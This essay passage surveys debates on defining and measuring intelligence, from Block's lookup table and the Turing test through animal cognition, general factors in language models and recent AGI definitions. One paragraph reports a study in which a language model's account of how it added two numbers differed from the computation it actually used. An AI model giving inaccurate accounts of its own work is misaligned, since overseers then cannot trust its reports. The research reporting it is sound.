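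The table would be enormous. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows $27^{1000}$, or about $10^{1431}$, strings of 1,000 characters. Most are gibberish, which the table could omit. Block counts only meaningful sentences, supposing that there are $10^{15}$ of these with 20 words each and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes $10^{1500}$ conversations, which he notes exceeds the number of particles in the universe.

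He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including machines that nobody could build.

### What the replies concede

Legg and Hutter avoid the objection by giving up the distinction Block cares about. They would count a lookup table as intelligent if it did well in enough environments, so their measure cannot distinguish a machine that thinks of a pun from one that repeats somebody else's.

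Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out Block's machine and that intuitions about such outlandish cases may not deserve much weight. This reply is reasonable in a practical guide to recognising intelligence, but in making it he concedes that a system could have all four of his behavioural marks without being intelligent.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts that Block is right in principle. He therefore adds a condition to the Turing test's conception of intelligence. A machine must be able to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He estimates that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of conversations a lookup table has to cover.

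Shieber argues that a judge can check this condition without opening the machine, because nothing in our universe could pass a test longer than a minute by memory alone. Physicists' estimates imply that the universe can store at most about $10^{120}$ bits, which Shieber raises to $10^{200}$ to be safe. Even a table of that size could cover only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Without the safety margin, the limit would be about 400 characters, or 24 seconds of speech.

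Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also allows for the time that information needs to travel through such a vast store, and so gives a shorter limit. A blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at a few seconds.

A machine could still pass one long test by luck, or by storing answers to the few questions it happens to get. Shieber proposes choosing the judge's remarks at random from all the possibilities and repeating the test many times. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would reply sensibly in at least three-quarters of 1,000 tests is about 1 in $10^{27}$. A judge who sees that result can therefore be nearly certain that the machine can handle at least half of all possible conversations, which is far too many to memorise.

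Real judges don't choose their remarks this way, though. They ask about the weather and people's jobs much more often than about most other things, so a machine could do well with a smaller table of likely conversations. Block suggested combining such a table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody," the program noticed the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. Shieber's limit on storage doesn't exclude every machine of this kind. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument against the test might succeed.

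Block had anticipated a condition like Shieber's. He pointed out that anyone who adds it has accepted his main conclusion, since the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also asked whether the machine must avoid exponential growth altogether or only postpone it for long enough. People may not meet the first requirement, because human brains might also rely on methods that would eventually need too many resources. His machine might meet the second. Shieber's calculation answers this last point well, because a pure lookup table cannot postpone the problem for even a minute.

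Turing may have had a similar answer in mind. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports Jack Copeland's view that Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast suggest a reply based on the practical limits of storage.

### Could the table be a mind in another form?

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether Block's table would be as stupid as Block says. He thinks nobody can yet rule out that cognitive scientists will one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often make a program faster by computing some results in advance and storing them. Someone could do this automatically with the mind program for every possible hour of conversation, until only a table was left. The table would also have to store the timing of each keystroke, since a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and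 702.

Nobody would have thought up the replies in this table. McDermott argues that the table could be an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. Anyone who calls the original intelligent therefore cannot simply dismiss the table.

This is a good answer to Block's remark that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. But to fill in the table, a computer would have to run the mind program through every conversation. One could say that the thinking happened during that run, and that the table only replays it, as a recording replays a performance. McDermott has shown that we cannot judge the table from the simplicity of the lookup alone, but he has not shown that using the table is thinking.

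### Searle's objection is about understanding

In Searle's Chinese room, a man follows rules to answer questions in a language he doesn't know. Searle uses this example to argue that no program, however sophisticated, is sufficient for understanding, whereas Block objects to one very simple way of handling symbols. The room could use a compact program with no giant table, so a limit on storage does not answer Searle's argument.

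A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not know what the words meant. His critics can say this just repeats the original intuition. Shieber calls Searle's premise an article of faith and declines to argue with it.

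Block rejected Searle's argument too, although he came close to it at the end of his own paper, where he doubted that a robot would be thinking if it calculated your behaviour from a theory of your psychology. In 2002 he told Shieber that this doubt went too far.

### Newell and Simon's symbol systems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, made one of the field's strongest algorithmic claims in their 1976 paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores symbol structures and uses them to produce and modify others. They hypothesized that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

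Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean only that any large enough symbol system *could be organised* to be intelligent. A payroll program, for example, manipulates symbols without being intelligent. They left open most of the details of how to organise such a system, though they thought searching through possible solutions was central. They also recognised the danger that had troubled Block's critics, and Block quotes their later statement that an intelligent system has to keep its search from growing exponentially. A chess player who considered 30 moves at each turn would face 900 sequences after two turns and 729 million after six, so she needs a way to ignore most of them.

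Newell and Simon's claim of necessity was a prediction that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They treated this as a scientific hypothesis that could be false, but it is hard to say what would count against it. Everything that runs on a digital computer manipulates symbols in the hardware, even a neural network, which learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections. The hypothesis is more interesting if the symbols must stand for the things the system is reasoning about, such as a chess piece or a person. It is unclear whether patterns of activity in a neural network count as symbols of this kind. Almost nothing could refute the hypothesis if any useful pattern counts, but today's language models seem to be evidence against it if the symbols must be separate items that the system combines by explicit rules.

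Even if the hypothesis were correct, it would not have justified writing the symbols and rules of AI systems by hand, as many researchers did, because training might have been a better way to produce them.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected both the hypothesis and the practice in the 1980s. Many earlier robots used their sensors to build a central model of the room, planned with it, and then acted. Brooks built robots out of layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. A lower layer might keep the robot from hitting things while a higher one made it explore. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of relying on a description that may be out of date.

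One of the robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without a signal from a central program that the robot had reached a can. Its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between the fingers. The parts coordinated their actions partly through their effects on the world.

Herbert is good evidence that a robot can do something useful in a messy office without a central model, but fetching a can requires little of what people usually mean by intelligence. Brooks hoped that adding more layers would eventually produce much more intelligent behaviour. But a robot that has to plan for something it cannot sense, such as a shop closing early tomorrow, seems to need an internal representation of it. Brooks's advice to engineers could still be sound for robots that don't need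 to plan this way, such as those that vacuum floors.

### What rich representations explain

Coelho Mollo takes a position between these views. He defines an internal representation as a state that carries information about something outside the system, or stands in for it, and that the system uses for this reason. Many cognitive scientists explain intelligent behaviour as the brain computing with representations. He objects that they explain automatic habits and perceptual biases in the same way, so the use of representations can't be what distinguishes intelligent behaviour from the rest of cognition.

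Coelho Mollo suggests that a more demanding kind of representation might explain some forms of intelligence. The system would have to store its representations, reuse them in other circumstances, change them from experience and combine them in new ways. Language is the best example. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog", because the meaning of each sentence depends on its parts and their arrangement. This ability to recombine parts would help a system cope with many unfamiliar situations. Coelho Mollo does not insist that it requires a language in the head, since neural networks might approximate the same structure with overlapping parts and flexible rules.

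But he gives two reasons why this explanation is only partial. The first is that moderately intelligent behaviour may need less. A crow might remember where it hid food using something like a map, which is useful for getting around but has no obvious way to express "if the snow has melted, the food is either gone or rotten". Less general and flexible behaviour might need only a still simpler structure.

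The other reason is that some of what explains intelligent behaviour is outside the head. People store information in written notes, landmarks and other people, and what they can do with it depends on their bodies. A sailor who finds a harbour with a chart may need a much less detailed mental representation of the coast than one who navigates from memory.

This account weakens the claim that intelligence requires rich representations. A crow may not need them, and even where they help, they may not be sufficient without a suitable body and surroundings. Coelho Mollo calls his account a plausible hypothesis, and showing which structures particular animals and machines use would take experiments.

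### Is reward enough?

In the 2021 paper *Reward Is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel whose only reward was eating nuts would need perception to find them, memory to recover the ones it had buried, and some understanding of other squirrels to keep them from stealing. They suggested that a powerful enough agent learning by trial and error to maximise reward in a rich environment would develop such abilities without anyone specifying them separately.

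"Enough" could mean that reward is enough as a goal, or that learning from reward is enough to produce intelligence. The first claim is close to Legg and Hutter's specification, because an agent would need many abilities to get the most reward in a complicated world. The second is a claim about a process, and the squirrel is weaker evidence for it because squirrels inherit much of their behaviour from ancestors that survived. An agent that started with nothing might need an impractical amount of experience, and the paper offers no guarantee about how quickly it would learn.

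Within a narrow field, DeepMind's AlphaZero supports the claim about learning. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, learning only from the rules and the results. Developers of language models, however, usually train them first to predict enormous amounts of human text and use rewards afterwards. A defender of the claim could call each correct prediction a reward, but if any measure of success in training counts as a reward, the claim no longer gives a reason to prefer one method over another.

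Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that a single number is a poor way to represent several goals. A delivery robot, for example, might have to trade speed against safety. A single reward fixes the relative weight of speed and safety in advance, so the robot may have to relearn how to act if its owner later becomes more cautious. A robot that kept the two scores separate could adjust more easily.

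Certain kinds of reward also cannot express some goals, as David Abel and others proved in 2021. Suppose a robot may go left everywhere or right everywhere, but must not mix the two, and its reward depends only on where it is and what it does there. If "always left" and "always right" both earn the maximum, then left and right must be equally good in every place, so mixing them earns the maximum too. The designer can solve this by letting the reward also depend on what the robot did earlier, so the proof is a problem only for simple rewards.

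### From AIXI to programs that run

AIXI specifies an agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it is far from a usable method because no computer can carry out the calculation that picks the best action. Researchers who want a program they can run have to decide which of AIXI's properties to give up.

Marcus Hutter's own version of AIXI, AIXItl, only considers programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per action. It first searches for programs that provably do not overestimate their future reward. In each cycle, it runs the programs that pass this check and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest reward estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, by AIXI's standard, as any agent within the same limits that can pass the check.

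AIXItl is computable, but each action takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps. Limiting program length to $l = 100$ bits, about the size of a 12-letter word in a text file, still allows roughly $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run each program for a single step, so the method is impractical even for a game as simple as noughts and crosses.

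In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Joel Veness, Hutter, Silver and others simplified AIXI much further. Their agent considers only environments in which the next observation depends on a limited stretch of recent history. It also samples some possible futures rather than working through them all, and takes more samples from those that look promising. The program ran on ordinary computers and, without being given the rules, learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. But it could not learn that a door opens only for players who have picked up a key if they did so before the stretch of history it considers.

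AIXItl and the Monte Carlo program come from the same specification, but they work quite differently and neither is AIXI. Someone could accept AIXI as the ideal and still reasonably refuse to build either. The Monte Carlo program's success is not evidence that a brain samples futures the same way.

### Several ways to add

Experiments with neural networks let researchers look for the algorithm inside a system that nobody programmed step by step. Some of the clearest experiments involve modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to do this addition with 59 numbers instead of 12, and described two methods the networks used in their 2023 paper *The Clock and the Pizza*. Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

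In the Clock method, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles, it can do this by multiplying their coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

In the Pizza method, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs are on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 4 and 10 because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every such line. Networks that use the method can compensate by arranging the numbers around several circles in different orders.

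The researchers could use this weakness to tell the methods apart, since a Pizza network should be less confident about numbers nearly opposite each other. They found that small changes to a network's design or starting values could change which method it learned from the same training data. Some networks learned both and used them in parallel.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the 1, which suggests that a system's own account of its algorithm may be unreliable.

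Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three other language models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also from 2025. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and argued that the models add using a version of the Clock method. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described similar models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* as using a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each respond to a certain pattern in the numbers. These descriptions may be compatible, since a collection of simple rules could approximate a rotation.

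In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the apparently different ways small neural networks solve modular addition are all versions of one more abstract algorithm. Two networks can therefore count as using different algorithms when described in detail and the same algorithm when described more generally.

The Clock and Pizza experiments are good evidence for multiple realisability, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same property. They show more than that one program can run on different hardware, because the networks compute different intermediate steps. Anyone who inferred a network's method from its correct answers alone could easily be wrong.

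Addition is much simpler than intelligence, though. It can be specified exactly, and a pocket calculator can do it. A task that required planning, language and learning together might be solvable by fewer methods, or by many more. The networks also all learned by the same general procedure, which repeatedly adjusts their connections to reduce errors. If intelligence belongs to the learner and not to the skill it produces, as Chollet holds, the experiments are limited evidence about intelligence, because they varied the skill and left the learning method mostly unchanged. To show that different *learning* processes can produce intelligence, researchers would need to compare systems that learn in different ways.

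### Does "intelligence" explain anything without a process?

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger XiXiDu, argues that "intelligence" is an empty explanation until someone names an algorithm. Saying that a machine used quicksort, a particular sorting algorithm, explains how it put a list in order, while saying that a "thinking machine" did it does not. XiXiDu suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic". "The AI will use its superior magic to take over the world" seems as informative as the same sentence with "intelligence", because neither version describes what the AI will do.

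This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the word to avoid describing a mechanism. But an explanation can be informative without describing the mechanism. One commenter on the post compares "intelligent" to "fast". "The cheetah won because it was fast" doesn't explain how the cheetah's muscles produce its speed, but it rules out a head start and lazy opponents. Similarly, "General Lee won because he was intelligent" rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck.

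Another commenter points out that luck can be hard to rule out. A general with an even chance in each battle will win four in a row one time in 16. Suppose brilliant generals always win and half of all generals are brilliant. Then a general with four wins has about a 94% chance of being brilliant. If only one general in a hundred is brilliant, the chance is about 14%. An observer who calls a general intelligent after four wins may therefore only be restating that he won.

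Explaining a general's victories by his intelligence is more useful if the explanation predicts something new. If he also learns unfamiliar games quickly and adapts when the enemy changes tactics, his intelligence may help explain the victories even though nobody knows what his brain was doing. One commenter doubts that success carries over between fields as often as people assume, and suggests that skill in battle and skill at chess have little in common. Researchers can investigate how often success carries over before they find the algorithm behind intelligence.

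XiXiDu's demand is more reasonable when someone wants to build or repair a system. Knowing that a program sorts correctly is enough to predict that 3 will come before 7 in its output, but a programmer who has to make the program faster needs to know whether it uses insertion sort or quicksort.

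## Comparing people, animals and machines

A failed intelligence test is harder to interpret than a failed attempt to sort a list. Anyone can see that a list is out of order without knowing the algorithm that produced it, but a person, animal or AI system that fails an intelligence test may have an ability that it had no chance to use in the test.

*Generalized, cross‑modal, and incrementing non‑matching‑to‑sample in rats* (Bruce, Eure and colleagues, 2023) describes how the psychologist Iver Iversen tried to teach rats to match lights in the 1990s. One key showed a steady or a blinking light, and the rat earned a reward by choosing whichever of two other keys had the same light. The rats got good at this, but their performance dropped sharply when Iversen moved the first light to a different key. They had apparently memorised the four possible arrangements of lights instead of learning to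 look for two that matched.

Rats do much better with smells. Peña, Pitts and Galizio (2006), in *Identity Matching-To-Sample with Olfactory Stimuli in Rats*, mixed scents into cups of sand. After a rat dug in one cup, it got access to two more, and digging in the one with the same scent earned a reward. By the end, the four rats showed signs of matching scents they had never smelled before. Someone who saw only the experiment with lights might conclude that rats cannot learn what "the same" means.

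### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes mistakes of this kind using a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats in mid-air than when it rests on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and to drop toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

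A better test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

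Firestone recommends the same care with machines and suggests three ways to take it, one of which is to give the machine human limitations. Changes to a photograph of a cat that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program label it a dog. When researchers filtered the program's input through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to cause this mistake became visible, and people shown the altered photograph briefly also tended to call the cat a dog.

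Another way to compare people and machines is to give people the machine's limitations. Some programs confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they have to pick a label from a fixed list. When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than expected by chance.

A fair comparison sometimes requires different tasks. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly fail if the patch gets slightly smaller. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but when researchers tested them on patches chosen to suit programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

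Some differences remained after this treatment. The image-recognition networks of the time could hardly learn to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million examples. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can learn similar tasks, so Firestone concludes that the networks lacked the competence.

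The rats are harder to classify. Bruce and colleagues taught some rats to pick the *different* scent, but the rats did not at first apply this rule to plastic objects. They had to train on one or two sets of objects before they could apply it to new ones. Of three rats trained on objects from the start, only one learned the rule, and it applied the rule to scents immediately. That rat seems to have learned about difference in general. The scent-trained rats may have learned something narrower, in which case their trouble with objects was partly a lack of competence.

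The human standard used in these comparisons can also be unfair. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", his word for scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A critic who counts a language model's arithmetic mistake as proof that it can't reason should first check how often tired adults make the same mistake.

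### Macphail's challenge

The psychologist Euan Macphail took the worry about unfair tests to its limit. In his 1982 book *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* and his 1987 article *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, he argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates, so researchers should adopt the "null hypothesis" that there is none. He attributed human superiority to an inborn capacity for language. He suggested that much of the intelligence of other vertebrates might consist of forming associations, which lets an animal detect what causes what, an ability that matters to every species in any habitat.

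Macphail's argument depends on what the psychologist M. E. Bitterman called contextual variables, such as hunger, the senses, the movements a task requires and the appeal of the reward. Bitterman compared goldfish and rats on a task in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. Rats usually adjust faster with each switch, but goldfish seemed never to improve. Macphail points out that Bitterman later withdrew the claim about goldfish.

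Most of the published replies to Macphail were hostile. One, quoted in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), called his hypothesis "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Early studies found that pigeons, like Iversen's rats, learned arrangements and not the idea of sameness, but later experiments were more favourable to his hypothesis. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) attributes the better results to two changes in training. The pigeon had to peck the first picture 20 times before the other two appeared, which probably made it treat that picture as something to match. It also trained with three pictures instead of two, which raised the number of arrangements to memorise from 4 to 12. Pigeons trained this way did as well as monkeys with new pictures and, like the monkeys,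 failed when both new pictures were shapes.

Colombo and Scarf conclude that these animals do not differ in kind, and that some only need an experimenter to adjust the conditions more carefully. But monkeys succeeded with two pictures and a single response. On Chollet's measure, an animal that needs more experience to acquire the same skill is less intelligent, so the third picture could count as extra teaching rather than a fairer test. Whether the pigeon results support Macphail therefore depends partly on whether intelligence includes learning from few examples.

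Other researchers think the evidence now counts against Macphail. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, cite work on birds to argue that intelligence does vary between species and that association does not explain everything animals do. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, an article about hunting spiders, mentions that monkeys and apes learn to sort pictures faster when they can attend to a single feature, while pigeons do not.

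A defender can always suggest another contextual variable. Macphail himself observed that there is no finite list of them, and Tom Zentall, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, accepts that it may be impossible to show that the hypothesis is false. This is a serious weakness, but particular explanations can be tested. If someone blames a fish's failure on hunger, a researcher can test fish at several levels of hunger and see whether any succeed. After enough such explanations have failed, it is more reasonable to believe in a difference than to wait for another explanation.

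### Equal ability, unequal scores

Suppose Ana and two AI systems take a test with 100 questions, and each can solve half of any new questions they can read. Ana can read all the questions and has seen none of them before, so she gets 50. System A remembers the answers to 40 questions from its training, so it gets those and half of the other 60, for a total of 70. System B can't read the diagrams in 20 questions, so it gets half of the remaining 80, which is 40.

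The three have equal ability, but their scores are 50, 70 and 40. The test lacks measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the measured property in the same way in every group compared. If $\theta$ is ability, $X$ is the score and $G$ is the group a test-taker belongs to, the condition is

$$P(X \mid \theta, G) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

In words, people and AI systems of equal ability should have the same expected score. When this condition fails, even the ranking can be wrong. A system that could work out 60% of the questions it could read, but had System B's trouble with diagrams, would score 48 and appear less able than Ana.

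Testers can find some of these problems by looking for questions on which people and AI systems score differently even though they do equally well on the rest. In this example, that would identify the questions with diagrams. Rewriting the 40 familiar questions would lower System A's score to 50. But these methods need some questions known to be fair to both. If every question favoured people to the same degree, the results would look the same as if people were more able.

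A question may also measure different things in different systems. Multiplying 347 by 702 in one's head tests a person's memory and concentration, but the same problem doesn't measure concentration in a pocket calculator.

### A general factor in AI systems

Several researchers have looked for a general factor like *g* in AI systems by treating each language model as if it were a person taking a set of tests.

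Ryan Burnell and colleagues found in an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results better than one. The next year David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one strong general factor in a much larger sample. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected results for models released between 2019 and 2025 to see how the pattern had changed. The last column below gives each analysis's main result, usually the share of the variation in scores that one factor or component accounts for.

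| Analysis | AI systems | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete results | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

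All the percentages are above the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people. Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked when developers were mostly making models bigger, and weakened when some began to specialise in long reasoning.

The fall to 64% is weak evidence for this because it comes from four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the largest component would typically account for about 60% of the variation by chance. Krakauer warns that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

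Krakauer also reports that, once the general factor is removed, 7 of the 10 correlations between tests turn negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of specialisation. But removing the factor would by itself produce an average of about −0.25. The five tests count almost equally in the factor, so what is left of each model's scores must roughly cancel out, with higher scores on some tests offset by lower scores on others. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average, as competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

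### Why the factor need not be *g*

A strong factor in AI systems could have different causes from the human one. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, and Krakauer finds that release dates account for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each test. If developers improved their models' Latin and chess by separate methods, at ten points a year each, scores in the two would be strongly correlated across five years of models, even if the skills had nothing in common. Removing the trend lowered Krakauer's figure for the factor only to 77%, so release dates don't fully explain it, but models released in the same month also differ in size and budget, which could also make their scores correlate.

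Developers also train their models on much the same internet text, and they know which tests other people will use. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI also found one dominant component, and asked whether skills carry over from one area to another or companies work on every benchmark at once. Neither explanation has much to do with why people who know many words are often good at rotating shapes. Unlike models, children aren't released in yearly versions or designed to do well on IQ tests.

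Ilić and Gignac suggest that the models show "achievement" rather than intelligence, meaning that their test scores mostly reflect knowledge picked up in training. The evidence does not settle this, because correlations between scores don't show what causes them, either in AI systems or in people.

A factor describes how scores vary together, not how high they are or how many abilities a system has, so a strong factor is not a sign of great ability. If every model in a sample did badly on all five tests, but some did consistently less badly than others, one factor could account for nearly all the variation.

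### Hendrycks's human yardstick

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors count an AI system as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, if its abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones underneath. They choose ten broad areas, test each with the kinds of tasks psychologists give people, and make each area worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI.

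| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The profile is useful even to someone who doubts the total. It shows that GPT-5 meets the full adult standard in mathematics but cannot form lasting memories, which no single number would show. It also lets critics challenge the definition in detail, which they couldn't do with a vague claim that AGI is near.

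The equal weights are hard to defend. A system that reached the adult standard in everything except storing memories would score 90%, though it would forget each day's work and might be useless as an employee. Averaging assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead, on the view that each ability is worthless without the others, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Averaging also gives a deaf adult little more than 90%, because she would lose most of the points for hearing, but few people would say that she falls short of general intelligence.

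The choice of areas can also be questioned. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an influential version of the theory. These include smell, touch and control of movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. Omitting them makes sense for software without a body, but it means the standard is not quite the versatility of an adult.

The zero for memory also depends on what counts as part of the system. A model that searches its own notes can use what it wrote the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such additions as covering up a missing ability. But people with poor memories keep diaries, and most of us would say they manage well.

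The most basic problem is that the theory describes how people differ from one another. The ten areas are separate in people partly because different people are good at different ones. Nobody has shown that the abilities of AI systems divide up in the same way, or that a question that tests reasoning in a student also tests it in a program that has read millions of similar questions.

### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

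In February 2026, less than four months after that paper, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks entitled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They argue that it does. They say general intelligence means enough breadth and depth of ability, and does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman powers. No person has all of these. They point to AI systems' results in mathematics, science and conversation, and think we would readily call a person with such results intelligent.

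Their evidence includes a 2025 Turing test in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual person. However, the model had been instructed to play a particular character. With only basic instructions, it was taken for the person 36% of the time. Since both results come from the same model, the lower one may reflect performance more than competence, but the higher one depended on help from the experimenters.

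Critics of such claims, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, answer that language models are still unreliable and often fail on problems unlike those in their training. This disagreement is mostly about evidence, since researchers can give models and people the same new problems and compare their errors. The results also change with each generation of models. GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 is better evidence for the view of Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors than anything they had in February.

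A disagreement about memory is different because both sides could accept every figure in the table for GPT-5. Someone who thinks general intelligence must include lasting learning will say that GPT-5 doesn't qualify. Someone who sides with the *Nature* comment could reply that a person with severe amnesia is still generally intelligent. More tests of GPT-5's memory wouldn't settle the disagreement. The same goes for the amount of practice a system needed, which is essential to Chollet's definition but matters little to a reader who cares only about what the system can do now.

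*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined a claim much like the one in *Nature*, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held only if AGI was defined by performance on tasks. It failed under definitions based on human abilities, levels of capability or efficient learning, and the result under a definition based on replacing workers could not be determined without data on jobs. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so another person might score them differently. But the main finding does not depend on fine judgments, because the definitions cover different things, such as results and learning.

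A simple way to tell the two sorts of disagreement apart is to ask both parties what result would change their minds. They disagree about the facts if they name the same experiment, and they are using different standards if each could accept any outcome of the other's experiment without changing their view.

### Slime moulds and plants

Slime moulds raise the same question because they solve some problems surprisingly well without a brain. The yellow slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is one huge cell that spreads out in a network of tubes. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth let it fill a small plastic maze and then put food at two exits. Over the following hours it withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, until one thick tube joined the two pieces of food by the shortest or nearly shortest path. Where two routes differed in length by only about 2%, it took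 either. The researchers concluded that cells can show "a primitive intelligence".

People agree that the slime mould found the path, but they dispute how much intelligence this shows. Later models explain the result with a simple rule that tubes carrying more fluid grow thicker while the others shrink. An electric current also divides among the routes through a maze, with most of it taking the route with the least resistance, and we don't call the current intelligent. The slime mould had also covered the entire maze before it chose a path, while a rat has to find its way from inside.

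Someone who defines intelligence by results could reply that the mechanism is irrelevant, but the maze shows only one kind of success. On Coelho Mollo's account, an intelligent system must also change in the light of experience, and there is some evidence that slime moulds do. In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine, which they normally avoid. Over several days, they began to cross as quickly as slime moulds on a clean bridge. The ones used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, so they had not just become tired or insensitive. This is habituation, one of the simplest forms of learning, and it is much simpler than what a crow does with an unfamiliar lid.

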